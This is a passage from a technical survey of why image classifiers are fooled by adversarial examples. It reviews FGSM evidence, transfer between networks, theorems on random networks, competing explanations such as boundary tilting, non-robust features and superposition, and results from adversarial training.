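The original evidence for the linear explanation comes mostly from MNIST, and the clearest part involves models with no hidden layers. The logistic model for telling 3s from 7s has one weight per pixel, and FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Extreme nonlinearity, the usual guess before 2014, can't be the cause there, and overfitting is unlikely because the model has little capacity and fits its data well. Goodfellow and colleagues add that a person looking at the perturbation would not readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

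"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" plots the ten raw scores of a deep maxout network as a single image of a 4 moves along the FGSM direction, with ε running from negative to positive values. The scores form long straight segments. A maxout network is built from linear pieces, so straight segments were expected, but they could have been short and jagged. The network kept giving wrong labels over wide ranges of ε, with scores that became more and more extreme, and gave the correct label only in a band around the original image.

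If linearity causes the errors, a model that is far from linear should fail differently. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a shallow radial basis function (RBF) network, which gives a class a high probability only near a stored point. With ε = 0.25, it misclassified 55.4% of the perturbed digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. The maxout network had made its mistakes with 97.6% confidence.

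The RBF network avoids confident mistakes, but its units generalise poorly because they tolerate little variation in how a digit is written. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deeper models with quadratic units, including deep RBF networks, but every model with enough of this nonlinearity to resist the attack had a high error rate even on its training data.

A linear score also keeps growing as the input moves away from the training data, so a nearly linear network should be confident about images that show nothing. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to their MNIST models and counted an error whenever a model gave any digit a probability above 0.5. The maxout network erred on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. The shallow softmax classifier erred on 59.8%, with an average confidence of 70.8%. The RBF network made no errors.

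"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tests two rival ideas. The first is that each network has its own quirks, which averaging over several networks should remove. The test used an average of twelve maxout networks trained from different random starts. Perturbations computed against the whole ensemble caused an error rate of 91.1%, and perturbations computed against only one member still caused 87.9%. The linear explanation accounts for this, since an average of similar linear functions is another similar linear function. The second idea is that a network trained to model the digits themselves, as well as their labels, should recognise a perturbed digit as unnatural. A model of this kind misclassified 0.88% of clean digits and 97.5% of perturbed ones.

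### Why the same perturbation fools different networks

In a nearly linear network, any perturbation that is large enough and sufficiently aligned with the loss gradient will cause an error. Adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions, and a second network with a roughly similar gradient will be wrong in much the same places. This is consistent with the ensemble result, which is a case of transfer. Transfer fits poorly with the older view that wrong answers occur in small isolated pockets.

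The similarity can be quite weak. Suppose two linear units have weights of size 1/√n, and their signs agree on a share a of the inputs. A sign perturbation computed on one unit then shifts the other by ε√n(2a − 1). If the signs agree on 55% of the inputs, just above the 50% expected by chance, the shift at ε = 0.1 is 0.28 for an MNIST digit and 1.7 for an Atari input. Random noise gives a shift of 0.1, as above.

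Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesise that gradients agree across networks because networks trained by current methods all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. That classifier's weights are much the same whichever part of the data it learns from, because learning generalises. Different networks should therefore misclassify the same images and give them the same wrong labels.

To test this, "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" computed adversarial examples on a deep maxout network and gave them to a shallow softmax classifier and a shallow RBF network. Among the examples that fooled the maxout network, the softmax classifier gave the same wrong label 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0%. Much of that gap arises because the two shallow models have different error rates. Among only the examples that each shallow model also misclassified, the softmax classifier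 agreed with the maxout network 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%.

Two models choosing independently and evenly among the nine wrong digits would agree 11% of the time, so even the RBF figure is high. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to a strong linear component in the RBF network's behaviour, since that network also agreed with the softmax classifier in 53.6% of cases. They concede that their hypothesis explains neither all of the maxout network's mistakes nor all of the mistakes that carry over between models. Agreement on labels is also only indirect evidence that models have similar weights, since two models might both mistake a 4 for a 9 because the digits look alike.

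In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how broad the adversarial regions are. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the network's classification, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for up to fifty directions. They then tried random mixtures of these directions.

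As Paiton and colleagues added directions, the distance to the nearest wrong answer grew slowly and smoothly, and it was much longer between directions in only a minority of cases. They counted only mixtures of directions that reached a wrong answer within the permitted pixel range. For an ordinary network, at least 40% of the mixtures they tried did so. The result fits broad, connected regions of wrong answers much better than isolated pockets. However, they examined each network separately, so their measurements do not show how much the regions of two networks overlap.

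### Theorems about random networks

Mathematicians have proved that a small step changes the decision of a network with random weights. The proofs cover networks with a single output f(x), whose sign is the decision, and measure distance in the L2 norm. Suppose the n inputs have a typical size of 1, so that x has length √n. A linear unit with random weights of size 1/√n then has an output of about 1 and a gradient of length 1, so a step of length 1 is typically enough to change its sign. This step is 3.6% of the length of an MNIST-sized input and 0.6% of the length of an Atari-sized one.

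Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that small changes to the input can fool deep ReLU networks with random weights. Their result covers fully connected networks of fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For any given input x and nearly every draw of the weights, following the gradient over a distance of about ‖x‖/√n flips the sign of the output, where n is the input dimension and logarithmic factors are ignored.

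The narrowing matters because a wide layer can shift the narrower one after it in any direction, even when many of the wide layer's units are off. The gradient therefore can't become very small anywhere near x. But the proof follows the gradient continuously, in effect taking many tiny steps, so it explains why gradient attacks succeed but not why one step is enough.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) answered this question for networks with one hidden layer in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. With smooth units, the output is at most of order 1 and the gradient has a roughly constant length. The second derivative, which measures how fast the gradient changes, is only of order 1/√n, again apart from logarithmic factors. The gradient therefore hardly changes over a step of constant length, and a single step does nearly as well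 as many. Bubeck and colleagues regard this as theoretical confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis.

A ReLU has a kink, where the second derivative does not exist, so for ReLU networks they bound the number of units that switch on or off. For a fixed step of length 1, the probability that a given unit switches is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n}} + \frac1n,$$

which is 13% for 784 inputs and 2.7% for 28,224. They add that for ReLU networks the step could even follow a direction that does not depend on the input, so that one perturbation pattern would serve for most images.

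The simulations used networks with up to six hidden layers. With one hidden layer, a gradient step flipped the sign of the network's output in all 10,000 cases once the input and the layer each had more than about 50 units. Deeper networks had to be larger before the attack always succeeded. The search allowed quite long steps, which may not be small perturbations for the smallest inputs, but the average step required stayed about the same as the inputs grew.

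Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved the single-step result for ReLU networks of any fixed depth, provided that no layer is exponentially wider than another. They also found that if the depth grows as a power of the number of inputs, a random network may compute an almost constant function, so no small change to the image can flip its sign.

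Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the limit on width and allowed a much broader range of units. They proved near-linearity only along the gradient direction, which is enough for an attack that follows the gradient.

In all of these proofs the attacker steps along the gradient, whereas FGSM uses only the signs of its entries. This makes little difference to the output wherever the network is nearly linear in every direction, as Bubeck and colleagues and Bartlett and colleagues prove for their networks. A sign step with ε = 1/√n has a length of 1, and if the gradient's entries follow a normal distribution, it moves the output about 80% as far as a gradient step of the same length.

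Image classifiers and Atari agents use convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. In *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, Daniely (2025) proved that random convolutional networks also have adversarial examples, without relying on gradients or linearity. The proof treats the values at each image position, one per channel, as a vector. If the first layer's weights are equally likely to point in any direction, rotating all these vectors together has the same effect as drawing new weights. Across all rotations, positive and negative outputs each occur a substantial share of the time. In a space of many dimensions, almost every point lies close to any region of substantial size, so some small rotation nearly always flips the output's sign.

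Daniely's result proves that a perturbation exists but doesn't give a way to find it. For units whose response is symmetric about zero, the proof holds for any layers of such units after the first, however nonlinear their combined effect. It therefore supports the claim that convolutional networks are vulnerable, but not the claim that linearity is the cause. The bound is also strong only for inputs with many channels, which excludes colour photographs because they have three.

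In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that a single gradient step of constant length flips the sign of a random convolutional network's output with a probability of at least 95%, and that this distance is essentially the shortest possible. Their proof requires a fixed depth, layers that do not widen much, and smooth activation functions, which excludes the ReLU. Every layer, including the input, must also have more channels than a multiple of the logarithm of the number of image positions, which is unlikely to hold for a three-channel photograph.

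### Random weights and trained weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its answer to an image is arbitrary and flipping that answer is not an error. The proofs also fix an image and draw the weights independently of it, whereas training adjusts the weights to particular images and could flatten the function around them. Bartlett and colleagues say it is an open question whether trained networks stay nearly linear and are vulnerable for the same reason.

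Some measurements suggest that ordinary training leaves networks fairly close to the random case. Daniely and Schacham trained MNIST networks with two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones, and scaled every image to a length of 28, so the distance in their theorem is about 1. Gradient descent found adversarial examples within a few units of most of the 1,000 images they tried. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that, during training, gradients shrink on the training images but grow on the test images, and the gap widens in proportion to √n. They suggest that a network's gradients tend to return to what they were at initialisation away from the training images.

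Some theorems also cover trained networks, but in much simpler settings than practical ones. Montanari and Wu cite one for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, which assumes that training ends with every training image classified correctly. Such a network is vulnerable if the number of training images is at most about √n, where n is the number of pixels. For MNIST-sized images, that is about 28 training images, far fewer than the 60,000 in the MNIST training set.

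## Is linearity the whole explanation?

FGSM relies on a linear approximation, and Goodfellow and colleagues took its success as evidence that linearity causes adversarial examples. Their inference combines three separate claims: that one step along the loss gradient finds adversarial examples, that the network is linear between the image and its adversarial version, and that linearity is why such examples exist.

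A single gradient-sign step reliably fools ordinary networks, though it works less well on networks trained on adversarial examples. Other methods work too. Goodfellow and colleagues also reliably produced adversarial examples by rotating the image vector by a small angle towards the gradient. The success of a single step doesn't establish either claim about linearity, and there is evidence against both.

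### Is the network linear along the step?

A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, so we can calculate exactly where one piece ends and the next begins. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives an algorithm for doing this along a straight line between two inputs. Along this line, the input to each unit in the first layer changes at a constant rate. If it is −1 at one end and 3 at the other, the unit switches on a quarter of the way along. These switching points divide the line into segments on which the first layer is linear. The algorithm then treats each segment as a new line and repeats the calculation for the next layer. It often takes only seconds for networks with over 60,000 units.

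Sotoudeh and Thakur applied the algorithm to lines that run from an image to an FGSM version that the network misclassified. The lines crossed many pieces, so the network was not strictly linear along them. Lines in the FGSM direction also tended to cross more pieces than lines of the same length in random directions. For ordinary networks on one of the two image collections they used, the median ratio of pieces crossed, FGSM to random, was 1.36. The lower quartile was 0.99, so for about a quarter of the images the FGSM line crossed no more pieces than a random one.

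A function with many small breaks in slope could still be nearly linear, as Sotoudeh and Thakur recognise. In the random networks of Bubeck and colleagues, a step on an Atari-sized input may switch about 270 of a layer's 10,000 units on or off, but the output changes almost linearly. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore also compared the gradient at the image with the gradient in every piece along the line. The average error was above 250%, so the linear approximation was poor.

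FGSM can work even so, because it doesn't need a constant gradient. The change in the loss over the whole step is

$$J(x+\eta)-J(x)=\int_0^1 \nabla_x J(x+t\eta)\cdot\eta\;dt,$$

and the attack raises the loss as long as this integral is positive. Suppose the gradient of a two-pixel model is (1, −1) at the image and (4, −3) a little further on. Measured against the first gradient, the error is 255%. But the signs haven't changed, and the loss now rises at a rate of 7ε instead of 2ε. An average error of 250% doesn't distinguish a gradient that grows from one that turns away.

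This reply defends FGSM but weakens the case for linearity. If the method needs only a loss that keeps rising, its success can't show that the loss is linear. Some evidence also suggests that the loss curves enough within the box to matter. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, object that linearity doesn't easily explain why PGD outperforms a single step. Catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on one-step examples suddenly loses its resistance to multi-step ones, is another sign of local nonlinearity.

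Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attack are more linear than ordinary ones. PGD training reduced the number of linear pieces along a line, and DiffAI, a training method that aims at provable robustness, reduced it further, in some cases to a fifth. It is therefore misleading to blame adversarial examples on networks being "too linear". A linear function with a gentle slope is hard to attack, so an explanation of adversarial examples has to account for why ordinary networks have steep slopes in directions that people ignore.

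### Linear classifiers that are hard to fool

A linear classifier can have many inputs and no adversarial examples, so linearity is not enough to cause them. Tanay and Griffin (2016) constructed such a classifier in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. Their images measure 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise in both classes, while the right half is black in one class and white in the other. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap, on 5,000 images of each class. It separated them perfectly and learned weights near 0 for the left half and near 1 for the right.

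With those weights an attacker can reach the boundary only by turning the right half mid-grey, which means changing 5,000 pixels by 0.5 each. A person would also place such an image between the classes. If the attacker continues, the image becomes a member of the other class. The model is exactly linear and has 10,000 inputs, but FGSM can't fool it with a small ε.

Tanay and Griffin also dispute the argument from dimension, in which the shift εmn grows with the number of inputs n. They argue that the output on the clean image, w·x, grows at the same rate if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, so the ratio of the two stays constant. To test this, they enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels per side by interpolation and added a little noise. The SVM misclassified 2.7% of clean digits at both sizes. To make it misclassify 99% of the digits, they needed a perturbation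 with an L2 norm of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one, which is a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

The result is compatible with the √n rule because that rule describes weights whose signs are unrelated to the image. The SVM's weights look like an average 3 minus an average 7, so its response to the digits is strong and grows with the size of the image. Because of this resemblance, Tanay and Griffin also doubt that the MNIST perturbations of 2014 are adversarial in the same sense as the panda's. The MNIST perturbations are easy to see and meaningfully push a 3 towards the shape of a 7, while the perturbation that fooled GoogLeNet was invisible and looked like noise. On this view, results for linear models on MNIST are weak evidence about deep networks on photographs.

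### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin base their own explanation on the fact that real images fill only a small part of the space of possible images. Real images hardly vary in some directions of this space, so a classifier's decision boundary can tilt along those directions without reducing accuracy.

A case with two inputs shows the effect. Suppose the first input, $x_1$, is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second, $x_2$, is close to 0 for both, with a standard deviation of 0.01. One classifier uses the sign of $x_1$, and its boundary is 1 away from a typical example. Another uses the sign of $x_1 + 20x_2$. It errs only if $x_2$ is more than five standard deviations from 0, so its accuracy is practically the same, but its boundary is less than 0.05 away from a typical example. Both classifiers are exactly linear, yet FGSM needs ε = 1 against the first classifier and slightly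 under 0.05 against the second.

For linear classifiers, Tanay and Griffin measure the strength of adversarial examples by the angle between the classifier's weights and those of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. This angle is 87 degrees for the tilted classifier in the example. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, controls the angle. Their SVMs approached the nearest-centroid classifier when regularisation was very strong, and overfitted the training data by tilting when it was very weak.

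Nobody can draw the boundary of a deep network in this way, but there is some indirect evidence. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) reports that training a network against stronger attacks brings its adversarial examples closer to the set of natural-looking images. The paper conjectures that this happens because adversarial training removes the boundary's tilt along directions of low variance.

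For linear models there is now an exact condition. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, compare the weights ŵ that a model has learned with the weights w⋆ that determine the true label. They call an attack consistent if it changes the model's answer but leaves the true score w⋆·x as it was. Within an L2 distance r of an input x, a consistent attack exists exactly when

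$$r\,\|\hat w_\perp\|_2 \;\ge\; |\hat w\cdot x|,$$

where $\hat w_\perp$ is the part of the learned weights at right angles to the true ones. If the model has learned the right direction, that part is zero and no consistent attack exists, whatever the number of inputs. In the two-input example the true weights are (1, 0) and the tilted classifier's superfluous part is (0, 20), so the condition again gives a distance of 0.05.

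The number of input values matters when the learned weights are even slightly wrong. In one example, the inputs are normally distributed with a length of about 1 regardless of dimension, and the learned weights have a correlation of 0.9 with the true ones and are otherwise random. A perturbation of length 0.05 can then fool the model on 46% of inputs with 784 values (the size of an MNIST digit) and on more than 99.9% of inputs with 28,224 values (the size of an Atari agent's input), according to the formula of Vilucchio and colleagues. High dimension therefore magnifies the effect of errors in the weights but doesn't cause them. Sparse models, in which most weights are zero, can behave differently.

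### Predictive features that people do not see

Boundary tilting suggests that adversarial examples come from mistakes in learning. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in 2019 that the network may have learned correctly from signals that people don't use. They define a feature as any function of the image that correlates with the label, and call it non-robust if an attacker can weaken or reverse that correlation with a small perturbation. Because training rewards only accuracy, a network uses every predictive feature it can find, including non-robust ones.

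Suppose that each of 10,000 inputs averages 0.05 in one class and −0.05 in the other, with added noise of standard deviation 1. A single input is almost useless for identifying the class, but averaging all of them reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, so the sign of the average gives the class with almost no errors. An attacker can turn an example of one class into a typical example of the other by shifting every input by 0.1, which is a tenth of the noise in a single input. The best classifier here is linear, and FGSM finds this attack in one step.

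*Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati, 2021) summarises one of the supporting experiments, in which Ilyas and colleagues removed non-robust features from the training images. Networks trained on the modified images were less vulnerable but also less accurate, as expected if those features carried real information.

In a more surprising experiment, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image towards a wrong class and labelled it as that class. A picture of a dog, for example, might be perturbed towards "cat" and labelled "cat". Every label looked wrong to a person, yet a new network trained on these images learned to classify clean images correctly. The perturbations must therefore have contained information about the classes that also applies to ordinary images. This would also explain transfer, because networks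 trained on similar data would learn to use the same information.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, accept the result but think that the perturbation activates combinations of useful internal circuits that happen to interfere with one another, and that a new network can learn from those. Salvatore and colleagues object that robust networks do more than ignore certain features, because the whole range of images they assign to a class shrinks.

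### Concentration of measure

Another group of explanations uses concentration of measure, the geometric fact that in many dimensions, almost every point lies close to any large region. Daniely's proof for convolutional networks also uses this fact, but these explanations assume nothing about networks. If a classifier labels less than half of all possible images "cat", then nearly every image in the cat region is close to one it labels differently.

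Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restate a theorem of this kind that Shafahi and colleagues proved. Images are points in a cube, with every value between 0 and 1, and U is the highest probability density that a class reaches anywhere in it. An image from that class is then either misclassified already or within an L2 distance r of a misclassified image, with a probability of at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi r^2}}{2\pi r}.$$

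If the class were spread evenly over the cube, U would be 1, and at r = 1 the probability would be at least 99.3%. For an Atari-sized input, r = 1 corresponds to changing each value by 0.006. The theorem applies to every classifier, linear or not, if its region for the class fills less than half the cube.

But real classes are far from evenly spread. For each class in three image collections, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found the smallest box that contains its images and is aligned with the directions in which they vary most. They wrote the box's volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$, where n is the number of input values. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels per side to 2.91 at 96, so the volume shrank faster than exponentially as n increased.

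A class that occupies so small a volume must have an enormous density, which makes the theorem useless. With λ = 2.91, the bound rises above zero only if the attacker may make a mean squared change of about 0.93 per value, when changing every pixel from black to white gives 1. The attacks in the study needed less than 0.001. The estimate of λ is rough, particularly at the largest size, where the researchers had to turn a few hundred original photographs per class into 30,000 images by rotating, cropping and filtering them. But the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of several hundred to make the theorem useful.

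Attacks became easier as resolution rose, even though the content of the images stayed the same. On the seed photographs, the mean squared change needed to fool the most robust network at each size fell 15-fold between 64 and 400 pixels per side. Attacks towards a chosen class showed the same trend. On the seed photographs, they needed on average 3.8 times the squared change of an untargeted attack at the smallest size and 2.3 times at the largest.

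Dimension matters in practice, though not for the reason the theorem gives. The decline was steepest in the collection of AI-generated images, where the task is to identify which program made each image. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect may be stronger when classification relies on weak cues. That would fit the account of Ilyas and colleagues, since a larger image can contain more faint but predictive detail.

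As Montanari and Wu point out, concentration of measure also doesn't explain why an attack as simple as FGSM finds adversarial examples so easily, even though it can show that they are everywhere.

### Features that share directions

A network often needs to represent more features than a layer has units. According to the superposition hypothesis, it does so by giving each feature a direction in the layer's activation space and letting the directions overlap. For example, three features can share a plane at angles of 120 degrees. Activating one of them by 1 then changes the readings of the other two by −0.5 each. This interference does little harm if most features are inactive in any given image, as they usually are.

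An attacker can slightly activate many features that overlap with a target feature. If 50 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, moving each by 0.05 in the right direction shifts the target's reading by 0.25. The calculation is the same as for a linear unit under a sign perturbation, with features in place of pixels.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. The rarer each feature is in the training data, the more features such a network packs into those units. They trained 30 networks at different levels of rarity and attacked each with a single gradient step under an L2 limit. Vulnerability rose with superposition, apart from a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, which suggests that superposition and vulnerability each affect the other.

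Nobody can yet set or directly measure the amount of superposition in a full-sized image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used an indirect measure for ResNet18, a standard photograph classifier. They trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations from a few features at a time and should be less accurate when more features overlap. The reconstructions were more accurate for networks trained to resist attack, which fits the hypothesis.

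They also counted the active autoencoder features, expecting attacks to activate more. At the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 features on average, FGSM examples 128, and PGD examples 351. At the first layer, FGSM examples activated about 28% more features than clean images, but the clearest sign of interference comes from PGD, the multi-step attack.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a task in which the true answer is always known. Each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence in total. The network has two linear layers with a narrow bottleneck between them. Because everything is linear, they could calculate the best L2 perturbation for moving an input from class j to class k:

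$$\delta \;\propto\; W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j),$$

where $W_e$ holds the weights leading into the bottleneck and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions the network uses to read out the two classes. The perturbations found by PGD pointed almost the same way, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97.

When Stevinson and colleagues made the bottleneck as wide as the number of classes, the network gave each class its own direction, perpendicular to the others. None of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any perturbation size they tried, because any perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the correct answer. That network was just as linear as the vulnerable ones. Like the half-black images of Tanay and Griffin, this result shows that linearity alone isn't enough to make a network vulnerable.

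The experiment also tested how often attacks transfer between separately trained networks. When the inputs for different classes were independent, the networks arranged their classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When certain classes tended to appear together in a fixed pattern in the training data, the networks arranged their classes in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred.

The evidence from realistic classifiers is more limited. Stevinson and colleagues put bottlenecks of various widths into vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, and tested how well overlaps between the final class directions predicted an attack's effect on the classes it was not aimed at. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with a bottleneck of two units, but that network classified only 59% of clean images correctly. With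 ten units, accuracy was 89% and the correlation was 0.16. Attacks still succeeded against the wider network, so overlap can't be the main reason there. Strong weight decay, a common form of regularisation, raised the correlation to 0.79 without an explicit bottleneck. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

### The images a network accepts as a cat

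Salvatore and colleagues look at the whole set of images to which a network gives a class with a probability above 0.9. They call this set the perceptual manifold of the class. To sample it, they start from an image of random noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes the threshold. They then measure in how many directions the samples spread, using the participation ratio

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

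where $\lambda_j$ is the variance in direction j. If the samples vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the rest, d is 20.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the samples spread over about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. For a standard ImageNet network, they spread over more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for natural images. Most of the samples look like noise to a person. According to Salvatore and colleagues, adversarial examples exist because the set of such samples fills so much of the space that every image lies close to it.

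They work this out for a simplified set, an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\!\left(0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\right)^2,$$

where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius. With D = 3,072, this falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid of few dimensions to about 50 for one of full dimension. The trend is the one they need, but the distance is still too large. An FGSM perturbation with ε = 8/255 has a squared length of only 3.

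Their theory also predicts that more robust networks have sets of lower dimension. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the dimension fell as robustness rose, as predicted, and the distance from random noise to the set grew. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250. In a few of their lowest-dimensional classes, the samples began to look like horses, dogs and deer.

Part of this agreement comes from the sampling method. If noise lies very close to the set, the search stops after a small move and the samples keep nearly all the variation of the noise they started from, so a short distance tends to produce a high participation ratio. It is still striking that almost any noise image lies so close to an image that a network confidently classifies as a cat, but the correlation doesn't show that high dimension causes the vulnerability.

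High dimension doesn't guarantee that a small perturbation can fool a linear classifier, as Tanay and Griffin's half-black images show. Their classifier labels an image "white" if its right half is bright enough overall. The set of such images extends in all 10,000 dimensions and includes many that people would hardly recognise as members of the class. But no image of the other class is near the set, so a small perturbation can't move one into it.

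### Which explanations compete?

Boundary tilting, non-robust features and superposition are all compatible with the linear explanation. Each may explain why a network's output changes sharply in some direction that people ignore, while the linear argument explains how small changes to many pixels add up along that direction. Stevinson and colleagues give a similar account, in which linearity makes gradient attacks possible and the arrangement of features determines which directions are sensitive. None of these explanations requires the network to be exactly linear, so the measurements of Sotoudeh and Thakur do not refute them.

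The two explanations differ on whether the network has made a mistake. If the boundary tilts because of overfitting, the steep directions reflect accidents of the training data, and better regularisation should remove them without reducing accuracy. If the steep directions carry non-robust features, removing them reduces accuracy. The experiment with wrong labels supports Ilyas and colleagues, because a new network shouldn't learn anything about clean images from perturbations that reflect only accidents. Even Tanay and Griffin note that their MNIST classifier would have made fewer errors with less regularisation. But both explanations can be true, because a boundary can tilt along a direction in which the data vary little but which still helps to predict the label.

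The superposition and non-robust-feature accounts differ on whether a network with unlimited room for features would still be vulnerable to attack. Under the superposition account, the network could give every feature its own direction, and attacks based on interference would fail. Ilyas and colleagues would expect it to remain vulnerable, because the fragile signals are in the data. The wide networks of Stevinson and colleagues don't settle which account is right, because their artificial task contained no fragile signals. A decisive test would vary superposition in a network trained on photographs, but Gorton and Lewis know of no method for doing that.

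The concentration theorems conflict with all the other explanations on whether adversarial examples are avoidable. If their assumptions held, every classifier would have adversarial examples, however it was trained. Pal and colleagues proved in 2023 that a robust classifier can exist if each class occupies a small enough volume and the classes are far enough apart. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that classes of real images do occupy small volumes, but they consider the separation between classes too hard to measure.

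## What happens when a classifier is trained on fast gradient sign examples?

The slow optimiser of 2013 had made training on adversarial examples impractical. FGSM needs only one extra gradient per image, so Goodfellow and colleagues could compute fresh examples against the network's current weights at every training step. They minimised an equal mix of the loss on clean and on perturbed images:

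$$\tilde J(\theta,x,y) = \tfrac12\, J(\theta,x,y) + \tfrac12\, J\big(\theta,\ x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)),\ y\big)$$

### The MNIST results of 2014

On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, training on FGSM examples reduced a maxout network's error even on clean digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%. Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and used its error on perturbed validation images to decide when to stop training. The larger network's clean error averaged 0.782% over five runs, compared with 1.14% without adversarial training, when it overfitted. Its error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence on those it still misclassified was 81.4%.

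Training on random noise of the same size gave almost no protection against FGSM examples. A network trained on images with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel misclassified 86.2% of them, and one trained on uniform noise between −ε and ε misclassified 90.4%. Random changes mostly cancel out, so noisy images are barely harder to classify than clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues later found the same on ImageNet, where a network trained on random-sign noise was slightly less accurate on FGSM examples than an ordinary network.

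### A penalty on the gradient

For small ε, the linear approximation behind FGSM also shows what this training does. The perturbation raises the loss by about ε times the L1 norm of the loss gradient, so

$$\tilde J \;\approx\; \tfrac12 J + \tfrac12\big(J + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x J\|_1\big) \;=\; J + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|\nabla_x J\|_1 .$$

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, to first order, training on an equal mix of clean and fast gradient sign examples is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty of weight ε/2 on the L1 norm of the input gradient. Training on L2-bounded examples instead penalises the gradient's L2 norm, a penalty Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve generalisation.

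For a logistic model with labels y = ±1 no approximation is needed. The worst perturbation lowers the score of the correct class by ε‖w‖₁, so the loss on perturbed images is

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w\cdot x+b)}\big).$$

This resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss, but here the term is inside the logarithm, so its effect shrinks once the model is confident. In the earlier three-pixel example, ε‖w‖₁ was 0.875. It raised the loss from 0.40 to 0.78 at a score of 0.7, but would add less than 0.0001 at a score of 10. The weight decay penalty does not shrink as confidence grows. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied weight decay to the first layer of a maxout network, a coefficient of just 0.0025 kept the training error above 5%.

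The penalty restrains the gradient only at the training image. The full objective also includes the loss at one corner of the permitted box, but it doesn't cover the rest of the box, where a multi-step attack can search.

### Networks that resist only one step

Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on FGSM examples from ImageNet. It correctly classified 88.7% of FGSM images with ε = 8 brightness levels, compared with 76.6% of clean images. They called this gain label leaking. The FGSM perturbation depends on the true label, and a single sign step is regular enough that a network can learn to recognise it and recover the label. The effect disappeared when the attack didn't use the true label or took several steps. The MNIST network of 2014 leaked labels too, but on at most 79 of 10,000 test images.

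Removing the label from the attack didn't make the network robust. Kurakin and colleagues trained another network on single steps towards the least likely class, with these accuracies at ε = 8:

| Test images | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 1.8% | 3.0% |
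| Many steps away from the true class | 26.4% | 23.5% |

A classifier trained on fast gradient sign examples can lower its loss in two ways. It can learn to classify all the images near the original correctly, or it can change its gradient so that the attack's single step lands on an image it classifies correctly. The second is called gradient masking. Both lower the training loss, so the loss doesn't show whether the classifier has become robust. Testing with projected gradient descent (PGD) does, because its small steps can find misclassified images that one full-sized step misses.

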